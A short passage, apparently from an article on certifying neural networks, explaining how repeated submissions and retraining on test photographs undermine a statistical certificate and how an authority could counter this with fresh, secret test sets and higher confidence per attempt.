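They also suggest that a developer whose system fails should find the cause, retrain and try again. Repeated attempts weaken the certificate. At 99 per cent confidence, a network just over the limit has up to a 1 per cent chance of passing by luck, so a developer who submits 20 such versions has up to an 18 per cent chance of passing at least once. Retraining on the test photographs would make the result misleading. The authority could limit both problems by choosing new photographs for each attempt, keeping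 them secret and requiring higher confidence each time.
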